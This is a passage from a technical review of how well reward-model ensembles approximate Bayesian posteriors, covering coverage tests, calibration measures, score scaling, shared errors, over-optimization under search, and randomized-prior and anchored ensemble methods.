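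| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), corrupted | 97.0% | 92.3% | 13 → 105 |

The sets grew as the images became less familiar, but not enough to maintain coverage. Ensembles were still among the best methods. On corrupted ImageNet, a single network had 85.3% coverage, and no method had higher coverage than the ensemble. Excellent coverage on ordinary test images did not predict coverage on altered ones, since the dataset with the highest coverage on ordinary images had the lowest on altered images.

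More recent papers disagree on how far the spread falls short. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured what an ensemble leaves out when its members differ only in their random seeds. They trained ensembles on many randomly reweighted versions of a dataset and split the uncertainty into a part due to seeds and a part due to the data. The data part was 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% for news articles and 66% for 900 skin images. An ordinary ensemble recovered 84% to 98% of the seed part.

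This suggests that seed-only ensembles capture most of the uncertainty. But the shortfall was largest on the skin images, where the researchers trained a small head on features from a frozen pretrained network, as many reward modelers do. The argument that the combined measure approaches the Bayesian one assumes a correctly specified model with identifiable weights and plenty of data, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks. They also compared uncertainty estimates only with each other, not with actual errors.

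*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compares spread with error for a published five-member ensemble that predicts a four-legged robot's next state. The members' disagreement is used as a penalty on the robot's reward. The actual error was no larger than one standard deviation of the members' predictions 16% of the time for one-step forecasts and 4.6% of the time for 100-step forecasts. Singh compares these figures with 68%, the value for a bell curve of known width. They are also far below the slightly under 60% expected from five exact posterior draws, which is lower than 68% because five values give only rough estimates of the center and width.

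Yet forecasts with more disagreement usually had larger errors. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 means the two have the same order. So the spread can rank predictions by reliability even when it differs from the size of the errors by a factor of 6 or more.

Two design choices contributed to the low coverage. The members shared 89% of their parameters, and the software fed their average prediction back to all of them after each step, which kept them from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, 100-step coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. In a similar test on Singh's own models, five separately trained networks reached 60% coverage, against 46% for five with a shared trunk. Exact draws would score about 60% too, but the result comes from only four stretches of data from one robot. For one-step predictions,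 the separate networks' squared error was still 2.6 times what their spread implied. Reward-model ensembles that put small heads on one frozen language model resemble the shared-trunk design.

### Does disagreement detect unfamiliar inputs?

Even a spread of the wrong size would be useful if it rose on unfamiliar inputs. Members do disagree more on such inputs, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether this adds anything to what the members already express individually. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σp², where the sum runs over the classes. It is 0 when all the probability is on one class. For an ensemble it splits exactly into two parts:

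U of the averaged prediction = variance among members + average U of the members.

For example, if two members give one of two classes probabilities of 90% and 50%, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction of 70% has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the 0.08 difference is due to the members' disagreement.

The researchers tested ten five-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared how much the members disagreed on ordinary test images with how much they disagreed on corrupted images and images from other sources. Disagreement was higher overall on the unfamiliar images, but only because each member was less sure about them. Among images on which the individual members were equally unsure, disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images differed by at most a few percentage points, and the difference was often not statistically significant.

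Replacing a small network with a larger one improved predictions for much the same images as replacing it with an ensemble, with a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10. This fits Dern and colleagues' theoretical result that the variance among random-feature models measures how much a bigger model would change the prediction.

The finding doesn't carry over directly to rewards. A classifier outputs probabilities that can flatten on a strange image, but a reward model outputs a single score with no measure of uncertainty. Its preference probability for a pair is close to 50% whenever the two scores are close, whether or not the responses are familiar. Disagreement may therefore be the only warning sign in a reward ensemble. For reward ensembles too, higher average disagreement on strange inputs is weak evidence that the ensemble is especially good at detecting them.

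### When nobody observes the true reward

No dataset records the true reward of a response, so the rank test needs a substitute, such as the score from a gold reward model. If gold scores generate the training comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, the ensemble members are estimating differences in gold reward, and the developer can calculate the true difference for any pair of responses. However, a gold model may be easier to learn than human preferences.

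*POETS* uses a similar substitute, a program that scores molecules, and checks its ensemble on candidates that its own policies generate. It finds a correlation of roughly 0.5 between variance and squared error, which is close to the maximum possible. Even with perfect calibration, each squared error is the variance times a random factor, which keeps the correlation below 1/√3, or about 0.58, if the errors are bell-shaped. But multiplying every variance by 100 wouldn't change the correlation, so like Singh's 0.90, it measures how well the ensemble orders the errors, not coverage.

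The other substitute uses human choices. If the ensemble gives response A a mean score of 1 and B a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, then the range within two standard deviations of the mean is 0.6 to 1.4 for A and −0.4 to 0.4 for B. A's plausible lead therefore runs from 0.2 to 1.8, so the probability that a judge prefers A should lie between 55% and 86%. Nobody observes that probability for one pair, but across many pairs with similar bounds, the share of choices that go to the higher-scoring response should fall within them.

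*RewardUQ* applies this idea to four kinds of reward model.

| Method | Where the spread comes from | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP heads | 20 small two-layer networks on one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA adapters | 8 sets of small add-on matrices inside the language model, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random deletions of features in a fine-tuned policy, whose probabilities imply a reward | 4 billion |
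| Bayesian linear head | A bell curve fitted around the peak of one linear head's posterior | 32 billion |

The researchers trained on three sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. They call a prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap, as in the example of A and B. The confident-but-wrong rate is the share of all pairs where the prediction is confident but the judge chose the other response. A combined score goes up with confident correct predictions and down with confident wrong ones.

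They also measure calibration in two ways. The expected calibration error sorts pairs into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the share of choices that match. The bound calibration error does the same for the bounds but counts only violations:

bound calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × max(average lower bound − observed share, 0).

If A's lower bound is 55% in a bin but judges choose A 50% of the time, the bin contributes 0.05 times its share of the pairs. Upper bounds give the same total, because swapping A and B turns each upper bound into a lower bound.

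Most configurations had a calibration error below 0.10 and a bound calibration error below 0.04. For the two models the researchers examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the bound error was below 0.01 under every method. But the bound error of the MLP heads rose sharply at 32 billion parameters on a general-purpose language model, and the researchers suspect overfitting.

The Bayesian linear head had the best combined score in most settings but scored below the MLP heads on one of the three training sets. The size of the language model and the choice of pretrained network mattered most. Both methods with a frozen language model did much better when that model had already had reward training on 26 million comparisons. From a general-purpose model, the adapters and dropout did better. Larger models brought diminishing gains in the combined score, which the researchers attribute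 to overconfidence.

The low bound errors are weaker evidence than they appear. The measure doesn't penalize width, so bounds of 0% and 100% would have no error. The bounds are also wide by design. If the errors in A's and B's scores are independent, the lead has a standard deviation of 0.28, and bounds 0.8 away on either side should contain the true lead 99.5% of the time. Averaging within bins can also hide violations. A bin with a lower bound of 60% passes if judges choose A 90% of the time in half its pairs and 40% in the other half, because the average is 65%. The researchers had also selected each method's settings partly for low calibration errors on a validation set.

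*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses numerical ratings in place of the true reward and trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the rating. Quantiles learned this way tend to cover fewer outcomes than they should, so the paper adjusts the resulting intervals on held-out ratings. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) proved this bias for linear models. Pan and colleagues' paper then compares the method with a deep ensemble. For each method, it keeps the half of the test responses on which that method was most confident and measures the share of the variation in their ratings that the method explained.

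| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.563 | 0.632 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.881 | 0.985 |

The ensemble's spread did help identify reliable scores. On UltraFeedback, the mean squared error was 0.473 on the half where the ensemble was more confident and 1.481 on a random half. But this again tests only whether the spread orders scores by reliability. Although the methods aimed for 90% intervals, the paper doesn't report how many ratings fell inside them.

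### Test the responses that optimization produces

Both comparisons of reward-model methods used responses from existing datasets and did not run reinforcement learning against the rewards. *RewardUQ* omitted reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation. Pan and colleagues warn that their calibration may not hold if the responses shift severely during policy optimization.

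Selection can break coverage even when the candidates are ordinary. In the earlier example of 100 responses, suppose the members of a five-member ensemble scatter around each raw score with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores miss the true rewards by the same typical amount. The ensemble then passes the rank test exactly, with the truth inside its range 67% of the time. But for the response with the highest raw score, the true reward lies below all five members about 73% of the time, instead of the expected 17%. Fresh draws from the exact posterior would still pass the rank test on that response, for the same reason that selection doesn't bias a posterior mean.

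Optimization by reinforcement learning adds a second problem, since the new policy may produce responses unlike any in the comparisons. A test therefore needs samples from the optimized policy itself:

1. Optimize against the ensemble mean as planned, and save the policy at several KL distances from the start. For best-of-n, use several values of n.
2. At each stage, generate responses to prompts that played no part in training, and pair each one with a response from the starting policy.
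3. Obtain the difference in gold reward for each pair, or collect many human judgments of it.
4. Train a second ensemble on the same comparisons from new random starts, and use its members to compute the ranks.
5. Plot the ranks separately for each stage, and count prompts, not responses, as the independent units.

The second ensemble matters because the first one helped to choose the responses. Because the first ensemble has only five members, the policy will favor responses that those five happen to overrate. Even exact posterior draws would fail the coverage test on responses chosen by their own average. Comparing the two ensembles on the same responses shows how much of the failure comes from testing an ensemble on responses it helped to choose.

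Human judgments make the test much less precise. With 25 judges per pair, the estimated lead has a standard error of about 0.4 when opinion is evenly split and 0.9 when 95% of judges prefer one response. If the members differ by only 0.1, this noise alone will put the estimated lead outside their range most of the time, much as label noise did in the regression results of Kompa and colleagues.

### What a failed test says about the mean

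An ensemble's spread can be badly wrong even when its mean is correct. In the noise-free linear model from the last section, the ensemble and posterior means nearly agree, but the posterior is ten times as wide as the ensemble, and the truth lies inside the range of five members only 9% of the time. With the 100 responses, by contrast, the ensemble passes the coverage test on ordinary responses even though its mean is only the raw score.

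Failing this test matters most to a developer who subtracts a penalty based on the spread. As Singh points out, the penalty's weight can make up for a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere. It can't make up for a factor that varies. In Singh's tests, the published ensemble's spread needed multiplying by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so a weight suited to one step would leave the penalty far too small at 100. Reward models could have the same problem if the factor differs between ordinary responses and optimized ones.

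A symmetric U-shaped plot suggests that the spread is too small but doesn't show whether the mean is right. If the truth falls mostly below the members, the ensemble overrates those responses. The developer can also check the mean without using the spread, by subtracting the gold difference from the ensemble's mean difference for each pair and averaging the results. The expected average is zero for a true posterior mean, even on responses that the policy found by maximizing that mean.

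## Check the reward scale, the number of members and their shared errors

Even if each member of a reward-model ensemble were individually a fair draw from the posterior, their average score could still be a poor posterior-mean reward. The members might score on different scales, or the posterior might rest on a wrong model of how judges choose. An average of only five draws is also rough, and it is rougher if the draws aren't independent.

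### Constants that comparisons can't fix

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so a member can add any amount c(x) to all its scores for prompt x, different for each prompt, without changing how well it fits the comparisons. More comparisons can't determine c(x), because none of them depends on it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied such cases, in which several reward functions fit even unlimited data equally well, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that the ambiguity is harmless for any use that gives the same result under all of those reward functions.

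Choosing a response by the ensemble mean is a use of that kind. If member m adds c_m(x) to its scores, the mean becomes

(1/M) Σ [r_m(x, y) + c_m(x)] = (1/M) Σ r_m(x, y) + (1/M) Σ c_m(x),

and the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. Best-of-n selection picks the same response as before. The best policy under a KL penalty doesn't change either, because the constant multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor.

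The minimum and the spread are different. The table shows two members' scores for responses A and B to one prompt, before and after adding 10 to both of member 1's scores.

| | A | B | A, after the change | B, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Member 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.75 | 7.5 | 6.75 |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5.5 | 4.25 |

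A's mean is 0.75 higher than B's before and after the change. But B now has the higher minimum instead of A, because member 2 now always gives the lowest score. The standard deviation is also now larger for A instead of B. A developer who penalized disagreement would penalize the wrong response, for a reason unrelated to the data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the minimum and the median "meaningless" when members settle on different constants. They add a small penalty to the training loss,

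η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01,

which pulls the two scores in each training pair toward a sum of zero and leaves their difference alone. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that developers often overlook this step, which can make the members' standard deviation far too large. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the constants for new prompts depend on how well each network generalizes. A developer can also score every response relative to one fixed reference response. That removes the constants completely, though the minimum and the spread then depend on the choice of reference.

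The constants matter when comparing scores across prompts, for instance to keep the best 30% of a dataset for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four human-rated responses each. They subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, so it doesn't affect best-of-n selection, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was for a model trained on pairwise comparisons. So although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the constants, the ones that networks learn contain some information about quality.

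### Members with larger scales

In principle, comparisons fix the size of score differences. But when the comparisons are separable, scores keep growing with training time, so two members that stopped training at different points can have different scales.

Members with larger scales dominate the mean. Suppose four members score A 1 point above B, and the fifth scores B 6 points above A. A's mean lead is (4 − 6)/5 = −0.4, so the ensemble ranks B higher even though four of its five members rank A higher. If the fifth member's scores are six times as spread out as the others' on every prompt, dividing them by six changes A's mean lead to (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the ensemble ranks A higher.

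Whether to divide depends on where the scale came from. If the members are fair posterior draws, the fifth represents a hypothesis on which B is much better, and the posterior mean includes that difference in full, so rescaling would move the average away from the posterior mean. If the scale is an accident of training, the fifth member should not get extra influence and rescaling is sensible, though it doesn't turn the members into posterior draws.

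Developers normalize reward scores in several ways, with different side effects. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) subtract a constant from each model's scores and divide by another, estimating both on data reserved for that purpose. Averaging the normalized scores then amounts to a weighted average with fixed weights, in which a model with twice the scale gets half the weight. This normalization doesn't remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt.

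*DARC* (2026) removes those too, by standardizing each model's scores over the candidate responses to each prompt. But this discards the size of the differences between a model's scores. If one member scores three responses 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 and another scores them 0, 5 and 10, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. A member that scores the responses almost equally then has as much influence as one that scores them far apart. A response's standardized score also changes when the developer adds or removes other candidates.

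*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardizes three rewards over each training batch before adding them, so that none dominates because of its units. Those rewards measure different aspects of an image, and the developer decides how much each aspect should count. The members of a deep ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so a Bayesian average should weight them by their posterior probabilities.

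### Averaging rewards or averaging probabilities

Bayesian model averaging usually means averaging predicted probabilities. Suppose three equally probable reward models score response A above a reference response by 0.5, 1 and 6. The average lead is 2.5, which corresponds to a preference probability of 92%. The models' individual probabilities are 62%, 73% and 99.8%. They average 78%, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.29.

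Preference probabilities don't appear in the expected-reward argument, so it supports using the average of the rewards, 2.5. The averaged probability is the right forecast of how often judges will choose A over the reference.

Averaging rewards and averaging preference probabilities can favor different responses. If response C has a lead of 2 under all three models, its mean lead of 2 is lower than A's 2.5, but its averaged probability of 88% is higher than A's 78%. Averaged rewards always give a consistent order, but averaged probabilities can form a cycle. If three members rank three responses X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, all with large leads, the averaged probabilities favor X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each by about two to one.

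Averaging rewards has its own weakness, since one member supplies 80% of A's total lead. If that member's lead were 12 instead of 6, the mean lead would rise from 2.5 to 4.5, while the averaged probability would stay at 78%. Leads of 6 and 12 predict almost the same comparison results, so the size of a very large lead comes mainly from the prior or the training procedure, and the ensemble mean is most sensitive to such leads.

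It is also doubtful that developers value a response in proportion to its Bradley–Terry score. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare a response that beats a good reference 99% of the time with one that beats it 99.9% of the time. People would see little difference between them. But with a KL coefficient of 1, optimizing the raw score multiplies the second response's probability by 10 relative to the first. Wang and colleagues propose optimizing

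u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response that is good enough. This is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference, and it reduces the factor of 10 to 1.01.

They tested the transformation by training a small language model for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference score was the estimated 85th percentile among 64 sampled responses to each prompt. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL distance, according to two evaluators. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, which follows from the algebra above because the score is constant for each prompt. Applying log σ without subtracting a reference score did worse than the raw reward, because the curve then bends at a point that depends on each prompt's arbitrary constant.

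With an ensemble, the order of the steps matters. Wang and colleagues' objective uses the probability that a response beats the reference, which under a posterior is the averaged probability. The developer should therefore average the probabilities and then take the logarithm, which gives −0.24 for A and −0.13 for C, so C is better. Averaging the leads and then transforming the result gives −0.08 for A and −0.13 for C, which wrongly favors A. Averaging probabilities is right here only because the developer has replaced expected reward with a different objective.

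Wang and colleagues also add transformed rewards for different properties. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the response, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. For example, a response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property scores higher than one with chances of 45% and 99%, even though their raw scores have the same sum.

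If the ensemble members are posterior draws, adding their transformed scores would be a mistake, because it would treat rival hypotheses about a single requirement as separate requirements that a response must meet. If two members assign a response a 95% chance of beating the reference and a third assigns it 0.25%, the average probability is 63%, but the product is about 0.2%, so one low score is in effect enough to reject the response.

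### When judges disagree

The posterior also depends on the likelihood, and the Bradley–Terry likelihood assumes that all judges choose according to one reward function plus noise. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what the fitted reward means when choices also depend on hidden context, their term for information missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge is.

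Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, but most users have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes, and the information is worth 10 to them and −1 to everyone else, while other content is worth 0. The information is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, so a chatbot that maximizes average value should provide it. But 80% of judges choose the other content, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives the information a reward of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the other content.

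Adding members can't correct this, because with enough comparisons every member gives a lead close to −1.39, and so does their average. The exact posterior under the same likelihood would also concentrate near that value.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a sufficiently flexible model, the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that judges prefer a response to the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if the variation among judges is independent between responses and has the same distribution for each, and that distribution isn't too irregular. Ordinary inattention might meet these conditions, but a dispute over one kind of content wouldn't.

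They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. In the example, if the information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average value would be −0.4, but every judge would make the same choices as before. A Bayesian who allowed for two groups of users would therefore remain unsure whether the average value was positive or negative. The Bradley–Terry ensemble would become certain of the wrong answer in one of the two cases, and its spread would not reveal the error.

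Random mistakes cause a milder problem. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, they choose even a vastly better response only 95% of the time. A model whose likelihood leaves out these random answers will estimate a lead of about 2.94 for that pair, however large the true lead is, and all members of the ensemble will share the error.

A better likelihood or a different kind of data can help. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of values for each response. The width of that distribution represents disagreement due to hidden context. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, it needn't shrink with more data.

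They tested the method on a dataset in which some judges compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the model, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in value on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the combined data. The drop correctly indicates that the combined data mix two standards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of the test prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Scoring by the low end of the predicted distribution instead reduced this to 13% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

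### How search exploits a small ensemble

Even if the likelihood and the scales are right and the members are independent, exact posterior draws, the average of M members differs from the posterior mean by a random error. For a given response, this error has standard deviation s/√M, where s is the posterior standard deviation of the reward. An optimizer favors responses where the error is positive, so the average is subject to the optimizer's curse, although the true posterior mean is not.

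Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a posterior mean reward of 0 and a posterior standard deviation of 1, with errors independent between candidates. The average of five ensemble members has a standard deviation of 0.45 at each candidate, and the highest of the 1,000 averages is about 1.45, but the expected true reward of that candidate is 0. With 100 members, the highest average falls to about 0.32 and the expected true reward is still 0.

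The error can also lead to a worse choice. If the candidates also include one familiar response that every member scores at 1, the response with the highest five-member mean is almost always one of the uncertain candidates, which are worth 0 on average. With 100 members, the familiar response almost always has the highest mean.

Halving the error takes four times as many members, while a wider search increases it only slowly. Afrin and Shihab proved that, apart from a constant for each prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most

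√(2v log K)

on average, where K is the number of candidates and v is the variance of the averaged error. The proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. For five members and 1,000 candidates, the bound is 1.66, compared with the exact 1.45. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the exact figure to 2.17.

Real responses to one prompt have a lot in common, so the members' errors on 1,000 responses aren't independent, and the highest error is smaller than in this example. But developers also search more widely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and reinforcement learning isn't limited to a fixed list of responses.

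The effect appears in single reward models (M = 1). When Eisenstein and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model to select the best of 64 summaries, it gave its own choices an average score of 2.88. Models that differed from it only in the random seed used for fine-tuning gave the same summaries an average of 2.63. A developer can likewise rescore the response an ensemble selects, using members that weren't used to select it. If all the members are independent posterior draws, this removes the exaggeration from the reported score, but it doesn't improve the choice.

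### Errors that members share

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. Write the error of member m at some response, measured from the correct posterior mean, as c + u_m, where all members share c and each has its own u_m. Let each member's error have variance s², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members. The shared part then has variance ρs², each separate part has variance (1 − ρ)s², and

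variance of the averaged error = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M].

With ρ = 0.6 and five members, the formula gives s²(0.6 + 0.08) = 0.68s², about the same as 1.5 independent members would. Adding more members can't bring it below 0.6s². The table applies the formula to the 1,000 candidates from before, all with a posterior mean of 0 and s = 1.

| Members | Winner's apparent reward, independent errors | Winner's apparent reward, ρ = 0.6 |
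|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.51 |

When ρ = 0.6, five members achieve most of the possible reduction, and the next 95 add very little. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found a similar pattern in final performance, which improved noticeably from three members to four but usually little from four to five. Shared errors would explain the smaller gain, but the comparison covers only three ensemble sizes.

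Reward-model ensembles have several sources of shared error. All members usually learn from the same comparisons, so they fit the same label noise. In the earlier two-weight linear model with noisy labels, this shared noise alone makes ρ about 0.99 over repeated datasets. If the judges favor long answers, every member learns to favor them too.

The members also usually start from the same pretrained language model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. When Eisenstein and colleagues scored the summaries above using models with a different pretraining seed, the average fell further, from 2.63 to 2.35. Models with the same pretraining as the selecting model had therefore shared some of its error. Eisenstein and colleagues add that all the members may extrapolate wrongly in the same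 way far from the training data.

The spread among members' scores doesn't measure the error they share. With ρ = 0.6 and s = 1, the variance among members is about 0.4. A developer who treated five members as independent would calculate a standard error of √(0.4/5) = 0.28 for their mean, but the actual standard error is 0.82. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the scores alone can fix this. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract the same amount from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence about quality, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check.

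Such evidence needs careful reading because nobody knows the correct posterior mean, so researchers have to measure errors against a stand-in for the truth. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four reward models was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. But they used another learned model as the standard, and any noise in that standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the members.

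Even measured against a perfect standard, the errors of independent posterior draws would be correlated, because every member's error includes the same difference between the true reward and the posterior mean. If the true reward varies around the posterior mean as much as the draws do, the correlation is 0.5, and four ideal members would appear equivalent to only 1.6 members with uncorrelated errors. This part of the shared error is harmless, since selecting responses by their scores can't favor responses whose true reward lies below the posterior mean.

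Overstatement at the selected responses is therefore more informative than the correlation. Afrin and Shihab measured it on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, by selecting the highest-scoring of 32 answers to each problem. Compared with single models, the average of five reduced the overstatement and raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points, so at least some of the members' errors must have canceled. But the language model solved only 3% of the problems, so this test is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

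## Bring the ensemble closer to a posterior

Ordinary training isn't designed to produce posterior draws, but researchers have modified it so that it produces them under stated assumptions. These usually include Gaussian label noise and a model that is linear in its weights. Most of the modifications were motivated by the spread among ensemble members, so a developer who optimizes the ensemble mean also has to check how each one affects the mean.

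### Perturb the labels and draw a prior function

The simplest method, sample-then-optimize, is to draw the starting weights from the prior and then train them to fit the data. It gives exact draws in the two cases described earlier, the noise-free linear model with α = τ and the very wide network in which only the last layer learns. He et al. credit the procedure to Matthews et al. and point out that the wide network's hidden layers keep their random initial features.

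Noisy labels need an extra step. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the following steps give an exact posterior draw in a linear model with label noise of variance σ² and a prior of variance τ² on each weight:

1. Add fresh random noise of variance σ² to every label, giving ỹ.
2. Draw a full set of weights w̃ from the prior.
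3. Find the weights w that minimize Σ (ỹᵢ − xᵢᵀw)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w − w̃‖².

Each ensemble member repeats all three steps with its own random numbers. With a single weight, an input of 1 and one label y, the minimum is at

w = (τ²ỹ + σ²w̃) / (τ² + σ²).

Since ỹ averages y and w̃ averages zero, the members' weights average τ²y/(τ² + σ²), which is the posterior mean. Their variance is

(τ⁴σ² + σ⁴τ²) / (τ² + σ²)² = τ²σ² / (τ² + σ²),

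which is the posterior variance. The weights also follow a bell curve, because they are a sum of two bell-curve variables, so they have exactly the posterior distribution. The noise added to the labels and the draw from the prior each supply part of the variance, and leaving out either would make the spread too small.

The same argument works for many weights. The posterior covariance is A⁻¹, where A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ². Each member's loss is smallest at A⁻¹(Xᵀỹ/σ² + w̃/τ²). The term in parentheses has covariance A, so the members' covariance is A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹. In the earlier two-weight example with a noisy label, the members' predictions now have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.22, the same as the posterior. The plain ensemble's predictions had mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.

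Osband and colleagues gave a second version, in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network, called the prior function. Training fits the sum to the noisy labels. The two versions are equivalent for a linear model but differ for neural networks, and they found that the second did significantly better in reinforcement learning. They suggest that separating the prior from the starting point of training helps. They also state that the draws are no longer exact once the network is nonlinear. The second version requires evaluating an untrained network alongside each member.

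The linear model's posterior mean doesn't require this randomness, though, because training a single network with a penalty toward zero already produces it. The average of five randomized members differs from the posterior mean by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.22/√5, or 0.55, and an optimizer can exploit that error. A developer who wants both the mean and the spread could take the reward from the single network and the spread from the randomized ones.

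### Anchor each member to a draw from the prior

Adding Gaussian noise makes sense for a numerical label but not for a judge's choice between two responses. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) leave the labels unchanged and keep only the penalty. Each member has an anchor, its own draw of weights from the prior, and is trained to minimize the usual loss plus a penalty on its distance from that anchor. An anchored ensemble takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, and Pearce and colleagues used five to ten networks.

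They analyzed the method by assuming that the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves over the weights. Exact posterior draws then require anchors that are more widely spread than the prior, with covariance

Σ_prior + Σ_prior Σ_like⁻¹ Σ_prior.

The second term makes up for the missing label noise, but it depends on the likelihood covariance Σ_like, which is impractical to calculate for a neural network. If the anchors come from the prior instead, the members have the correct mean but too little variance. In the one-weight example with σ = τ = 1, their variance is 1/4, while the posterior variance is 1/2. With 99 labels instead of one, their variance is 1% of the posterior variance.

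The variance is exact in directions that the data don't constrain at all, so the shortfall is worst where the posterior is already narrow. This may be tolerable for reward models, because the most worrying responses are those unlike anything in the comparisons.

The analysis covers only one peak of the posterior. Pearce and colleagues argue that many peaks of a neural network's posterior are equivalent, so it wouldn't matter which one a member reaches. For instance, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. That argument doesn't apply to the earlier two-valley example, where the valleys assign different rewards. The proof doesn't show that members reach each valley in proportion to its posterior probability.

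Pearce and colleagues compared wide anchored ensembles with an exact Gaussian process on Boston house prices. The difference shrank as they added members and widened the networks, but a small difference remained even with 40 networks of 1,024 hidden units each. On ten standard regression datasets, anchored ensembles clearly beat published deep-ensemble results on the three with the least label noise, and did about as well or worse on the other seven. Human comparisons are noisy, so reward modeling may be more like the seven noisier datasets.

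The benefit was larger on unfamiliar inputs. After training on pictures of clothing, five ordinary networks were at least 90% confident about 30% of unrelated CIFAR photographs, compared with 6.5% for five anchored networks. But five networks with an ordinary penalty toward zero were that confident about only 11.5%, so most of the improvement came from having any penalty. The anchors mattered more on images of pure noise, where the ordinary penalty raised the rate from 4.5% to 14.3% and the anchors lowered it to 0.6%.

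### Add the missing variance in wide networks

Very wide networks have another problem, because the functions they start from have covariance 𝒦, while the posterior that matches their training has prior covariance Θ. He and colleagues correct this by adding a fixed random function to each member:

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ θ*.

Here ∇f(x, θ₀) measures how strongly each starting weight affects the output, and θ* is a second, independent draw of starting weights with the last layer set to zero. This function has covariance Θ − 𝒦, which is the missing part. With squared error and noise-free labels, each trained member is then a posterior draw in the limit of infinite width. If the labels are noisy, training also requires the same perturbed labels and penalty as before. The added computation is negligible.

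Adding the correction to a standard ensemble, or to Osband and colleagues' method when labels are noisy, doesn't change the ensemble's limiting mean. A developer who uses only the mean therefore gains nothing from the correction.

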